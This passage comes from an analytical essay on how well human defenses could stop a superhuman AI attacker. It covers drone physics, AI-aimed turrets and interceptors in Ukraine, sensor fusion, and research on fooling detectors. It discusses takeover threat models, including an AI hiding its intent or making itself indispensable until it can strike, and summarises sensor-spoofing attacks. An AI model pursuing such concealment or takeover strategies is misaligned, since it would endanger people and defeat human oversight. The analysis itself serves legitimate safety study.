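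Kokotajlo said he would be more optimistic about the defenders' odds if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one had an aligned AI. He doubted this would happen, because he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thought even a six-month gap would be fine, since both taking over and building defenses across the physical world would take years.

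Davidson has a point about industry. If a robot economy doubles every year, as it roughly does in AI 2027, a side that starts at the same size but six months later has about 71% as many factories as its rival at any given moment. Armies have won wars despite larger disadvantages. But the 71% figure assumes that the two sides start equal and that their factories are equally good. Six months of AI research could matter much more than six months of construction if it produced a weapon the defenders couldn't counter.

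### Methods nobody has listed

The most general argument for the attacker is that it would think of something better than drones. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected that Buterin takes the attacker's tools one at a time in his essay and argues that each might not work. A superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any specific plan humans can come up with, in which case refuting those plans does little to show that defenders could hold it off.

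*The Problem* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, develops the argument further by comparing the attacker to a chess program. A person playing against one can't predict its winning moves, but can still predict losing. The real world offers far more kinds of moves than chess, so defenders could prepare for a hundred attacks and still fail to foresee the one that comes. However, unlike chess players, who have the same pieces and see the whole board, the sides in a war have different forces and incomplete information, which can help either side.

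As a minimum for a superhuman AI, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to win, as a modern army would against one from the 11th century. But it grants that they wouldn't develop technology 10,000 times faster, because experiments take time. They could reduce the delay by planning as carefully as the designers of space probes, who can run few tests, and by working with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which allow quicker experiments.

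MIRI adds that the attacker could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work. If it had ten independent methods and the defenders had a 90% chance of stopping each, they would have only about a 35% chance of stopping all ten. In practice the attacks wouldn't be independent, one that failed early could expose the others, and the attacker would have to divide its resources among them. Even so, a strong defense against one weapon would give limited protection against an attacker with many.

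*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* presents a similar idea, the "single domain theorem," which holds that the whole defense fails if the attacker can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, since "sufficient for a takeover" means that the other domains can't save the defenders. The useful question is which domains qualify. The post estimates, speculatively by its own account, that biology strongly favors offense, that computer security moderately favors it, and that the balance in physical defense depends on the context.

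#### What drones can't do

Physics sets some of the limits on drones. A hovering drone stays up by pushing air downward, which takes a power of at least √(W³ / 2ρA), where W is the drone's weight, ρ is the density of the air and A is the area its rotors sweep. A two-kilogram drone with four 25-centimeter propellers needs at least 125 watts. If half a kilogram of that is a good lithium battery, holding about 125 watt-hours, the drone can hover for at most an hour. Adding a kilogram of explosives raises the minimum power to 230 watts and cuts the maximum time to about 33 minutes, and real drones fall short of both times.

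A superhuman designer is still bound by this formula but can change its inputs. Bigger rotors reduce the power needed, though they make the drone easier to see. Wings are much more efficient than rotors for long flights. Gasoline holds roughly fifty times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, although a small engine wastes most of it and makes a lot of noise. An insect-sized drone flying at five meters per second would need more than five hours to cover 100 kilometers, and an ordinary wind could blow it backward. It also can't carry enough explosive to get through a wall, so it has to reach exposed people.

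Production is another limit on the attacker. To kill all eight billion people with one drone each, it would need 16 billion drones if the defenders stopped half of them. If it started by making a million a month, the rate at which the factories in AI 2027 make robots, and doubled its output every year, this would take more than ten years. But the attacker wouldn't have to hit everyone. It could destroy power stations, water pumps and food warehouses, and most of the deaths would then come from hunger.

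So the argument from unknown methods is fairly weak when applied to drones. It gives good reason to expect surprising tactics and better designs, but not a small battery-powered drone that carries a heavy bomb across an ocean. Defenders can prepare for anything with rotors or wings, even if they can't predict its exact design.

#### What the attacker can do instead

The argument is much stronger when applied to the whole war, because the attacker need not rely on drones. It could release a disease, attack computers, or combine several weapons so that each covers the weaknesses of the others. Viliam, a commenter on Buterin's essay, imagined an attacker that releases a virus and uses a list of everyone who owns good air filters to have those people shot. Drones could do the shooting, and they would have far fewer targets than in an attack on the whole population. Even if air filters and interceptors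 each worked as intended, people would need both to survive.

The attacker can also get around a drone's limits by striking before anyone realizes there is a war. Range matters little if the drones launch from a warehouse across the street from their target, as Ukraine showed when it launched drones from trucks inside Russia. MIRI expects a superintelligence to make itself either undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively.

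An attacking AI would probably find it easier to get drones by making itself indispensable to the military than by building them in secret. A secret program to build a billion drones would need factories, batteries and explosives on a scale that would be hard to hide from suppliers and satellites. In AI 2027, the attacker doesn't need secrecy because the generals order the drones themselves.

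## What AI adds to aiming and firing at drones

If the attacker has to fight its way in, defenders can let AI aim their weapons, as Ukraine already does with some of its own. It has machine guns that track and aim at drones automatically, and interceptors that steer themselves into their targets. These have brought down real drones, including fast ones, but figures for how often they hit per attempt are scarce. Once software has replaced slow human reactions, most of the remaining delay depends on how fast bullets fly and motors move, which smarter software can't change.

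### How a gun aims itself

A gunner has to aim at the place where the drone will be when the bullets arrive. A rifle-caliber bullet takes about 1.5 seconds to travel 800 meters. A drone crossing at 40 meters per second moves 60 meters in that time, and the bullet falls roughly ten. Automated fire control deals with this in a loop that repeats many times a second:

1. A radar or microphone gives a rough direction. A camera turns that way and finds the drone in the picture.
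2. Software measures the drone's direction and distance again and again, and works out its speed and course.
3. It estimates the bullet's flight time, calculates where the drone will be by then, recalculates the flight time for that new distance, and repeats until the two agree.
4. It corrects for gravity, wind and any movement of the gun, and motors turn the mount to the resulting aim point.
5. The gun fires when the predicted miss is small enough, for instance smaller than the spread of the bullets.

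*Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel*, from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media, describes much the same sequence for the Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret with a heavy machine gun. A human operator watches but doesn't have to keep the drone in the sights.

Most of the technology for automatically aiming and firing at drones predates recent AI. The American Phalanx gun, which entered production in 1978, could already detect, evaluate, track and engage targets automatically, but it weighs six tons and is mounted on warships. Recent AI mainly adds the ability to recognize a drone in an ordinary camera image and tell it from a bird. This makes much lighter and cheaper systems possible, such as the Sky Sentinel, which costs around $150,000.

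The developers told UNITED24 Media that a millimeter of play in a moving part could become tens of meters of error at a distance. This is plausible, since a millimeter of play ten centimeters from the pivot throws off the gun's aim by about a hundredth of a radian, enough to miss by eight meters at a range of 800 meters. Software can correct a constant error, but it can't do much about a joint that shifts with every shot.

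AI also can't steer a bullet that has already left the barrel. If a drone accelerates sideways at a rate *a* while the bullet is in flight for a time *t*, it ends up ½*at*² away from its predicted position. With a sideways acceleration of 10 meters per second squared, about the strength of gravity, the drone can dodge by about 11 meters at a range of 800 meters, but by only 30 centimeters at 200 meters, where the bullet arrives in about a quarter of a second.

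An attacker could make machine guns much less useful at long range by having its drones swerve at random, no matter how intelligent the AI aiming the guns was. Swerving uses energy and slows the drones' approach, and the defenders can fire more bullets over a wider area. But the guns' useful range would still shrink, leaving less time to shoot.

### How an interceptor finds its target

An interceptor can correct its course throughout its flight. A radar or a human pilot usually guides it close to the target. If it can home by itself, an onboard camera or infrared sensor then takes over for the last seconds. Software finds the target in each frame and measures how its direction is changing. If the target grows larger while its direction stays the same, the two are going to collide, so the interceptor has to turn only when the direction drifts.

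A common rule for this is proportional navigation:

*a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*

Here *a* is the interceptor's sideways acceleration, *V* is the speed at which it and the target approach each other, *ω* is how fast the direction to the target is rotating, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the two approach each other at 80 meters per second, the direction is rotating at 0.05 radians per second and *N* is 4, the interceptor has to accelerate sideways at 16 meters per second squared.

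A cheap computer can easily handle the formula, but finding the target is harder. A Shahed is about 2.5 meters wide. At 500 meters, it appears about five pixels wide in a thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 40-degree view, and a bird or a bit of warm cloud can look similar. The picture gets better as the interceptor gets closer, but the interceptor then has less time to react.

How long an interceptor takes to reach a drone depends on their speeds and the direction of approach. The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor, flies at over 300 kilometers per hour, according to C4ISRNet's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). It needs about 16 seconds to close the last 500 meters if it chases an ordinary propeller-driven Shahed from behind, but less than four if it meets the Shahed head-on.

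Russia's newer Geran-5 has a jet engine and flies at up to 600 kilometers per hour, according to h.ua's *Україна збиває лише 60% реактивних «Герань»* (2026). An interceptor flying at 300 kilometers per hour can't catch it from behind. It would have to approach head-on, and the two would close the last 500 meters in two seconds. Better software would help the interceptor use those two seconds, but a faster interceptor would help more.

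The American IonStrike uses a more traditional method in the last seconds of flight. A ground radar directs it toward the target, an infrared seeker guides it in, and a proximity fuse sets off the warhead nearby, so it doesn't need a direct hit. According to the U.S. Army (2026), an operator can also call off an IonStrike in flight or redirect it to another target. This is useful against a swarm, because an interceptor isn't wasted if its target has already been destroyed.

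### What a faster gun is worth

In the earlier example, software raised the number of drones a gun could stop from four to 22, but those figures left out the time needed to start firing. In another example with assumed numbers, a gun can hit drones up to 800 meters away and has to stop them before they come within 50 meters. A group of drones flying straight at it at 40 meters per second takes 18.75 seconds to cover the 750 meters in between.

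A human crew needs 8 seconds to start and 4 seconds per kill, so it stops two drones. An automated gun needs 1 second to start and 2 seconds per kill, so it stops eight. That difference could decide whether a small raid succeeds.

If the defenders get a much better AI that cuts the start from one second to a tenth of a second, the gun stops nine drones instead of eight.

| Gun | Drones stopped at 40 m/s | Drones stopped at 100 m/s |
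|---|---|---|
| Crew: 8 s to start, 4 s per kill | 2 | 0 |
| Automated: 1 s to start, 2 s per kill | 8 | 3 |
| Automated, start cut to 0.1 s | 9 | 3 |
| Automated, 1 s per kill | 17 | 6 |
| Automated, range doubled to 1,600 m | 18 | 7 |

At 100 meters per second the drones take only 7.5 seconds, and the crew doesn't fire a shot. The automated gun still stops three, but the faster start adds nothing. A shorter time per kill or a longer range would help instead. Both depend mostly on hardware, since the gun has to turn, fire a burst and wait for the bullets to arrive.

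Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. A crew that needs eight seconds to start would be too slow against drones that leave it only six.

AI can also choose the order of targets, which the table leaves out. If half the drones come from the opposite side and the mount needs three seconds to swing around, an automated gun that alternates between the two sides stops four drones instead of eight. If it shoots at one side first and then swings around once, it stops seven. An intelligent attacker would respond by staggering its drones so that the most urgent one is always behind the gun, and the defenders' best answer is probably a second gun.

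### Turrets in combat and in tests

In October 2026 the Ukrainian air force announced that AI turrets in Kyiv had shot down jet-powered drones, including the Geran-5. Its spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said he had at first doubted that the turrets could engage such fast targets (Defense Express, *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones*). But he also said that they reach about a kilometer, work only when the drone approaches at a suitable angle, and are "not some kind of panacea" (Ayobami, 2026, *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*).

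These statements establish that the turrets can hit a jet drone, but not how often they do.

The drones may also be flying below their top speed when the turrets hit them. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer, says in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the drones come in low at the end of an attack and may slow down to steer into the target. One did so when attacking a bridge in Kyiv. The turrets in Kyiv are .50-caliber machine guns, whose ordinary bullets don't burst and so have to hit the drone itself, although he describes the turrets as filling the air with shrapnel. An attacker with better guidance might not need to slow down, which would make the drone harder to hit.

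Kyiv had 12 of these turrets in early October. Each has a range of one kilometer and covers about three square kilometers, so together they cover less than 5% of the city. They can protect bridges and power stations but not whole neighborhoods. Covering all of Kyiv once, without overlap, would take about 270 turrets. At $150,000 each, they would cost only about $40 million, roughly the price of 13 Patriot missiles. But with a single turret covering each neighborhood, an attacker could easily overwhelm it by sending many drones at once.

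Soldiers at the front use a smaller turret from the Ukrainian company UFORCE. It has a 7.62-millimeter machine gun with a range of up to 800 meters, and more than ten military units had it by May 2026, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukranian military now equipped with AI-enabled C-UAS turret*. It is mainly meant to stop drones controlled through fiber-optic cables. The turret detects the drone, tracks it and calculates its path, and the operator presses one button to confirm the shot. Ukraine's defense ministry said soldiers have used it in combat but gave no hit rate.

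The U.S. Army is working on the harder problem of aiming at drones with a gun on a moving vehicle. The software uses the vehicle's sensors to subtract the vehicle's own bumps and turns from the apparent motion of the drone. The Army adapted it from fire control that it had developed for a scout helicopter. Barth (2026), in *Army Armaments Center develops new counter-UAS capability*, reports that the system destroyed drones in an April 2026 test at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, but doesn't say how many drones it fired at or how many rounds it used. The developers plan to raise the speed of both the vehicle and the drones in later tests.

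The public numbers for the Edda, a small turret from Austin, Texas, come from its makers. 9 Mothers' *Edda / AI POINT DEFENSE* advertises a 23-kilogram machine that listens for drones, refines its aim with a camera, and fires a shotgun at targets 10 to 100 meters away. It can supposedly turn 5 degrees in under 15 milliseconds and aim to within 1.5 arcminutes, or about 4 centimeters at 100 meters, which would be excellent for a shotgun. If it kept up that speed, it could turn to face the opposite direction in about half a second, which would solve much of the problem of attacks from two sides.

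The drawback is the short range. A drone at 40 meters per second flies from 100 meters to 10 meters in 2.25 seconds, so even a very fast mount would have time for only a few shots. The makers advertise a cost starting at $7 per target, which presumably covers ammunition but not the turret. Shephard's *US military tests AI-powered CUAS turret against drone swarms* reports that the chief executive of 9 Mothers said the Edda had completed "a large number" of tests but couldn't disclose details. The company shares field-test results only with selected buyers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't check how good they are.

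### Two very different success rates for interceptors

In June 2026 Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that a new interceptor system automates 95% of the interception process and had passed combat testing against Shaheds in the Kharkiv region (Zavadska, *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, 2026). That process runs from launch to destruction, according to 24 Канал's *Українські дрони-перехоплювачі вже автономно збивають "Шахеди"* (2026).

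The 95% figure measures how much of the work the machine does, not how often it hits. An interceptor could fly 95% of the mission by itself and still miss most of the time. The remaining 5% could be important if it includes the decision to attack. Udinmwen (2026) is headlined *Ukraine's interceptor identifies and strikes Shaheds with no human control*, but the article's summary puts the human share at 5%.

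The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) gives a "mission success rate exceeding 60%" for Ukraine's interceptors as a whole. But C4ISRNet reports figures from Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, that suggest a lower rate. In February 2026, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, a success rate of about 24%.

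Both numbers could be true. Some interceptors never find their target, some turn back, and several may chase the same drone. The 60% might count only the flights that got close enough to attack. The figures also cover different periods, and batteries perform worse in the February cold.

This difference changes how many interceptors a defender needs. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, three interceptors give a better than 90% chance of stopping a drone. At 24%, it takes nine. Even the lower rate is affordable against Shaheds. Stopping one would take slightly more than four interceptors on average. At $3,000 to $5,000 each, and assuming none can fly again, those would cost roughly $13,000 to $21,000, while a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000.

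But most of this success isn't due to AI. A commander in one of Ukraine's best-known interceptor units, who goes by Phoenix, said his pilots fly mostly by hand because "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working." StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Air Defense Supremacy* also reports that people fly most interceptors manually, using thermal cameras at night. So these results largely reflect human pilots flying cheap drones, and autonomous interceptors could have a higher or lower success rate.

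### What the whole defense stops

Ukraine's most reliable statistics give the share of Russian drones stopped by all its defenses combined, including guns, missiles, aircraft, interceptors and jamming. In *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XV*, Welsch (2026), who keeps a database of the air war, puts this share at 90% for March 2026. Russia launched 6,462 long-range drones that month, many of them decoys, and 671 got through. The share had fallen from 97% in February 2025 to between 80% and 87% in the following months before recovering.

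Welsch also found that the rate didn't drop in the largest attacks, one of which involved 982 drones and missiles within 24 hours. This is good news for defenders, since a saturated defense should do worse as attacks grow. However, the attacks were spread over a night and the following day, and across a very large country. A superhuman attacker could send the same number at one city in ten minutes.

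Several weapons can achieve a high overall interception rate even if none of them is accurate on its own. If drones have to pass three defenses and each stops half of those that reach it, the three together stop 87.5%.

The drones' speed hurt the defense more than their numbers did. In September 2026, Ukraine was stopping about 60% of jet-powered drones, compared with 90 to 95% of other types, according to figures that Ihnat gave the Financial Times and h.ua relayed. Later that month, the rate for jet-powered drones was 55% (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). In late October it was just under 60%, although it reached 80% in some attacks (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*). By the end of November, it had reached 77% for one week (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*).

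Such a fast recovery counts against the idea that one new drone design leaves defenders helpless. But AI guns can't have contributed much to it, because there were few of them and each covered little ground. Murdoch mentions F-16 and Mirage fighters, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones. Even at 77%, Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones that week, by Vivdych's count, compared with about 70 drones of other types. The percentages imply that Russia sent roughly 1,100 jet drones and 800 others, so jet drones were by then the majority.

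### Lange's complaint about demonstrations

Marc Lange, who writes about military technology as techwars (2026), thinks the industry is fooling its customers. In October 2026 he called it a "dirty industry secret" that most interceptor demonstrations bring down few or no target drones. His two main reasons are that cheap sensors and the AI that controls them are hard to train and tend to glitch or produce false readings, and that the real world is much messier than buyers without a background in computer vision realize.

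He adds that many suppliers now depend on code they don't understand, written by AI models like Claude and ChatGPT. Traditional interceptors use expensive sensors to make the final approach as predictable as possible, whereas the new companies promise that AI will do the same cheaply. He points out that Ukraine still employs thousands of interceptor pilots, and it probably wouldn't if the autonomous versions worked as well as the videos suggest.

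Lange's claim about "most" demonstrations is hard to check because he doesn't name any or count the hits and misses, and his post also advertises a series of articles on the subject. But other evidence supports it. Ruitenberg (2026), in *At a NATO range in Latvia, hits and misses*, reports mixed results from tests there and quotes an officer who thinks that drones are "a couple of steps ahead" of the countermeasures. Ukraine's tests of interceptors against jet drones failed in the summer of 2026, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian outlet Lenta.ru in *Стало известно о провале украинских испытаний* (2026). A Russian outlet has an obvious reason to repeat this story, but the story is consistent with the low interception rates of that September. Phoenix's remark about AI features that don't work is probably the best support for Lange, because it comes from someone who uses the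 drones and has nothing to gain by criticizing them.

The combat results don't refute Lange either, because his complaint is about autonomy and human pilots got most of the interceptor kills. The turrets in Kyiv are better evidence against general pessimism about AI aiming, but their task is easier. A turret sits still, can have a good camera and a radar feed, and its equipment doesn't have to fit into a drone that costs a few thousand dollars.

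So he is probably right about many of the products on sale in 2026, but it is less clear what this means for a war against a superhuman AI. A better AI could fix bad image recognition, perhaps quickly, by writing and testing better software for the same cheap computer. It couldn't fix a camera that captures only five pixels of the target. When asked what was holding interceptors back, Phoenix said that his unit needed better radar.

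### Targets that don't fight back

The published tests lacked an active opponent. Fortem Technologies, an American company, announced that five of its interceptors had captured five drones in what it called the first autonomous five-against-five intercept. But the targets were flying pre-programmed missions, according to C-UAS Hub's *Fortem reports autonomous counter-swarm drone test using SkyDome system*, so they couldn't react to the interceptors. The French company Thales brought down 80 small quadcopters with a radio-frequency weapon, but a company representative told Janes that Thales had downed them individually and hadn't tested any swarm activity.

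The Army's April test involved shooting from a moving vehicle, and its planned summer assessment of IonStrike was to use "representative one-way attack drones." Neither account mentions targets that adapted to the defense. The Edda's makers may have tested against such targets in private, but no public result shows an AI gun or interceptor beating drones that adapted to it during the attack.

Combat in Ukraine is the closest thing to such a test. Russia has put infrared spotlights on the backs of some drones to blind interceptor pilots and armed others with air-to-air missiles. About a third of the drones in its mass attacks are foam and plywood decoys, according to C4ISRNet. These tricks work against software as well as people, and perhaps better, since a bright light in a thermal camera could hide the few pixels the software needs.

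Russia makes these changes between attacks, though, and Ukraine then has weeks or months to respond. A superhuman attacker could send fifty drones, note which way the guns turned and how far away they opened fire, and give the next fifty a different route a minute later. The defenders' AI could change its tactics just as quickly, for instance by holding fire with some guns during the first wave to hide their positions, but it couldn't move a gun across the city in that minute.

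## What AI adds to detecting and tracking an attack

Guns and interceptors only help against drones the defenders have found, which is why Phoenix, the Ukrainian interceptor commander, wanted better radar. AI can pick drones out of noisy data and combine readings from many mediocre sensors into one good picture. But sensors that seem independent often share a weakness, and a superhuman attacker would look for it.

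### How separate reports become a track

Sensor fusion takes roughly five steps:

1. Software puts all the reports on the same clock and the same map. A drone flying at 40 meters per second moves 20 meters in half a second, so a small clock error puts it in the wrong place.
2. The software decides which reports belong to the same object, usually by pairing new reports with existing tracks so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. A report that fits no track may start a new one.
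3. It updates each track by averaging the predicted position with the new report, giving more weight to the more accurate of the two.
4. It classifies the object as a bird, a friendly drone or an attack drone, based on its shape, sound, radio signals and way of moving.
5. It assigns the track to a weapon that can reach the object in time, ideally without sending two weapons after the same drone.

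The standard tool for the third step is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960. Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is 500 meters away, with a typical error of 20 meters, and a radar with a typical error of 10 meters measures 530. The filter gives the radar report a weight of 20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8, so the new estimate is 500 + 0.8 × 30 = 524 meters. Its typical error is about 9 meters, smaller than that of either the prediction or the radar.

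Filters often check whether a report is plausible before using it. In this example, a common statistical test would discard any report more than about 44 meters from the predicted position. This removes large errors, but it can also discard a correct report about a drone that has just turned sharply.

Dickerson, Kearney and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion of Cellular ISAC and Passive RF Sensing for UAV Detection*, combined radar and radio measurements to track a real drone in North Carolina. The radar reported the drone's position four times a second. Radio receivers with GPS-synchronized clocks also located it about every four seconds by comparing when its signal reached each of them. The radio positions were off by 472 meters on average, and once by almost five kilometers, but discarding the implausible ones cut the average error to 26 meters. After similar checks, the radar alone covered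 only 77.3% of the flight, with an average error of 21 meters, while the combined track covered all of it with an average error of 22 meters.

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the unfiltered radar data had also covered the whole flight, with an average error of 26 meters. The drone also broadcast a radio signal throughout, which an attacking drone wouldn't do. And since there was only one drone, the test provides little evidence about the second step, matching reports to drones. There are 3.6 million ways to match ten reports to ten drones. Good algorithms don't have to try them all, but they can still confuse two drones that fly close together.

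### Which steps use learned models

The first step still relies mostly on geometry and accurate clocks, but learned models do much of the recognition in the fourth step and increasingly find objects in the raw data before fusion starts. In *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, picks targets out of the radar clutter caused by waves and passes them to an older statistical tracker. This combination beat existing methods in every scenario tested.

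Matching and updating mostly rely on statistics, with some learned components. *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) adds a learned motion predictor to three simple physical models, which assume steady speed, steady acceleration and a steady turn. *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models* (Wei, Liang and Meyer, 2025) also combines the two approaches, because statistical methods work in many situations, while learned ones do better with plenty of labeled examples but usually give no measure of their own uncertainty. This hybrid achieved state-of-the-art results on driving data.

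Cars' movements are easier to predict because cars mostly keep to their lanes and models can learn from huge amounts of recorded traffic. Nobody has recordings of a swarm directed by a superhuman AI, so a model trained on human attacks might predict its movements badly. Defenders should keep physics-based models as a backup, since the drones' motors still limit their acceleration.

### Fusion systems in tests and in service

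The U.S. Army has chosen Lattice, AI software from the defense company Anduril, for a mobile counter-drone program called IBCS-M. According to DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025), Anduril said that Lattice made four interceptions in four attempts during a seven-day trial in Arizona. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A system that succeeds 70% of the time would have about a one-in-four chance of making all four interceptions.

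Anduril also said it took hours to connect a sensor and a weapon it hadn't known about beforehand. This may matter more than the four hits, because armies own a lot of equipment that was never designed to work together. At Flytrap 5.0, a 2026 exercise in Lithuania, Lattice linked more than 30 sensors and weapons, according to Free Press.

IBCS-M takes its name from the Army's wider Integrated Battle Command System, or IBCS, which puts the radars, launchers and command posts of air and missile defense on one network, so a launcher doesn't have to depend on its own radar. But the Army complained in October 2025 that the hardware's bulk "limits maneuverability, mobility, and emplacement," which makes the network hard to move with troops who are trying to avoid being hit.

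Echodyne, a radar company, and Moog, which makes weapon stations, tested a smaller combination at Fort Hood in Texas. Army Technology reports that their system detected, tracked and engaged drones in under three seconds, with machine learning helping to classify the targets. A drone flying at 40 meters per second covers less than 120 meters in that time, which is tolerable if the radar detects it a kilometer away. Army Technology doesn't report how many drones the system hit.

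CURTAIN CALL, a project of U.S. Africa Command (AFRICOM), launches a "curtain" of small drones in front of an attack once a human operator approves. *AFRICOM advances drone swarm defense system in second field test* (Weiler, 2026) reports that the system tracked several attacking drones at once in a California test that spring and passed their positions to the defending swarm in nearly real time. The test included nine interceptors in a three-by-three pattern, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With ‘Zone Defense’ Concept For Countering Drones*. AFRICOM did not release the number of interceptions or the cost of each. DroneXL notes that the system has so far been reported only to have tracked a coordinated attack, and that descriptions of it as having defeated one go too far.

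Better measurements should be possible. At the Army's Warden event in May 2026, 17 companies tried their equipment against more than a dozen types of drones, and Army experts compared the companies' data with the drones' true flight paths under a new common standard. But Feeney (2026), in *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology*, gives no scores and quotes the director of the responsible center as saying there are "no failures for our industry partners."

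#### Fourteen thousand microphones

Ukraine's acoustic network has had a much harder test than any of these. Its largest part, Sky Fortress, had almost 10,000 sensors in July 2024, according to Defense One's *Ukraine’s cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024). *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper by NSATU, NATO's assistance and training command for Ukraine, puts the number at about 14,000. AI separates the sound of a drone from background noise, and the network sends the drone's location to gun crews' tablets. At $400 to $1,000 per sensor, the whole network costs $6 million to $14 million, about as much as a few Patriot missiles. NATO has committed money for 15,000 newer sensors, according to UNITED24 Media.

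NSATU mentions an attack in which the defenders stopped 80 of 84 drones. That result depended on the gun crews as well as the microphones, and the night was probably one of the better ones. Still, it shows that a cheap network of microphones can guide an effective defense, and losing a few of them hardly matters.

But sound travels slowly, which limits how much warning acoustic sensors can give. FENEK, another Ukrainian acoustic system, gives about three kilometers of warning against a Shahed, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine's FENEK acoustic system now detects cruise missiles*. A jet drone at 600 kilometers per hour covers three kilometers in 18 seconds, and the sound takes almost nine of those seconds to arrive. A large network gives more warning because it hears the drone many kilometers before it reaches its target, but this doesn't help if the attacker launches from a truck parked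 near the target.

### Three sensors and one trick

Suppose three different sensors each detect 70% of drones, and their misses are independent. All three miss a drone 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time, so together they detect 97.3%.

Suppose the attacker has one trick that defeats all three sensors 10% of the time. The combined detection rate falls to 0.9 × 97.3% = 87.6%, so out of 1,000 drones, 124 get past the sensors instead of 27. To get as many through by weakening each sensor separately, the attacker would have to cut each one's detection rate from 70% to about 50%, which is why a superhuman attacker would look for shared weaknesses first.

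Adding more sensors that the trick can fool doesn't help the defenders much, because no number of them can detect more than 90% of the drones. But adding one sensor that also detects 70% of the drones and is immune to the trick raises the total to 96.3%.

Real sensors get many chances to see each drone, so independent misses matter less. A camera that misses a drone because of a passing cloud may find it a second later. But a weakness that the sensors share can last for the whole flight, so looking again doesn't fix it.

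An attacker can exploit some of the weaknesses that sensors share without any clever trick. A hill blocks both radar and cameras, and a smaller drone generally reflects less of a radar's signal, makes less noise and fills fewer pixels in a camera image. Shrinking the radar echo enough to matter is hard, though, because the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance. To halve the range at which a given radar detects a drone, the attacker has to make the drone reflect 16 times less.

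### Experiments on fooling detectors

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) attacked software that recognizes drones by their radio signals. They transmitted a weak, specially designed signal alongside a drone's own. Five detectors that had missed the drone less than 10% of the time then missed it 71.5% to 100% of the time, and in most cases at least 99%. The detectors still found most of the other drones, so an operator might not have noticed the attack. In the digital version of the experiment, random noise of similar strength had almost no effect.

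The researchers did this in an office, with idle drones three to seven meters from the receiver, and they had designed the signal using copies of the same types of detectors. Doing it outdoors against unknown equipment would be harder. As defenses, they suggest training detectors on such signals and watching for unusual transmissions. An autonomous drone has little need for such a signal, because it can keep its radio off.

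Adding more sensors should help. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, finds that combining data from several sensors makes systems more robust when an attacker targets one of them. But the benefit depends on how the software uses the data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems that combine a camera with radar. Mildly blurring the camera image cut one system's detection score by 20% and more than tripled another's error in estimating distances, although the radar data was untouched. Deleting 70% of the radar data made little difference to any of the five.

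That last result mainly reflects the systems' reliance on the camera rather than robustness. A defender who bought such a system would pay for two sensors but, in bad conditions, might get little more than the performance of one. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the software estimate how reliable each sensor is at the moment, check the sensors against each other, and fall back on the better one when the other fails.

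Checking sensors against each other works only if the attacker can't fool them all at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) described 3D-printed objects that, over 90% of the time, hid from both cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A later study did the same to cameras, lidar and radar with a single object, according to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026). *Agent-OBJ* (2026) generates misleading objects using only the detectors' confidence scores. An attacker in a war wouldn't normally see those scores, but it could buy or capture the same sensors and practice on them.

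False signals can also make a system detect objects that don't exist. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching images and lidar data of imaginary cars and pedestrians into 400 recorded driving scenes, and the software accepted the phantom in 85.5% of them. They didn't build the equipment needed to do this to a moving car. Their simulation assumes that the attacker has already produced both false signals in the right place at the right time, which is most of the difficulty. But it does show that agreement between two sensors is weak evidence that an object is real if one opponent can send false signals to both.

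*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) suggests two remedies: hardware that can prove nobody has tampered with a sensor's output, and extra sensors with different weaknesses. The extra sensors are probably more useful against drones, because a decoy or a false radio signal can deceive a sensor without tampering with it. It would be hard to build a bomb-carrying drone that both looks like a bird to a thermal camera and is too quiet for a microphone to detect.

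Most of these experiments involve cars, whose sensors are cheap and have to work where strangers can get close to them. Military systems can use better sensors, spread them over many kilometers, and keep their software secret. But the attackers in the experiments were small teams of academics. A superhuman AI could test far more tricks and would need only a few that work.

### Missed drones and false alarms

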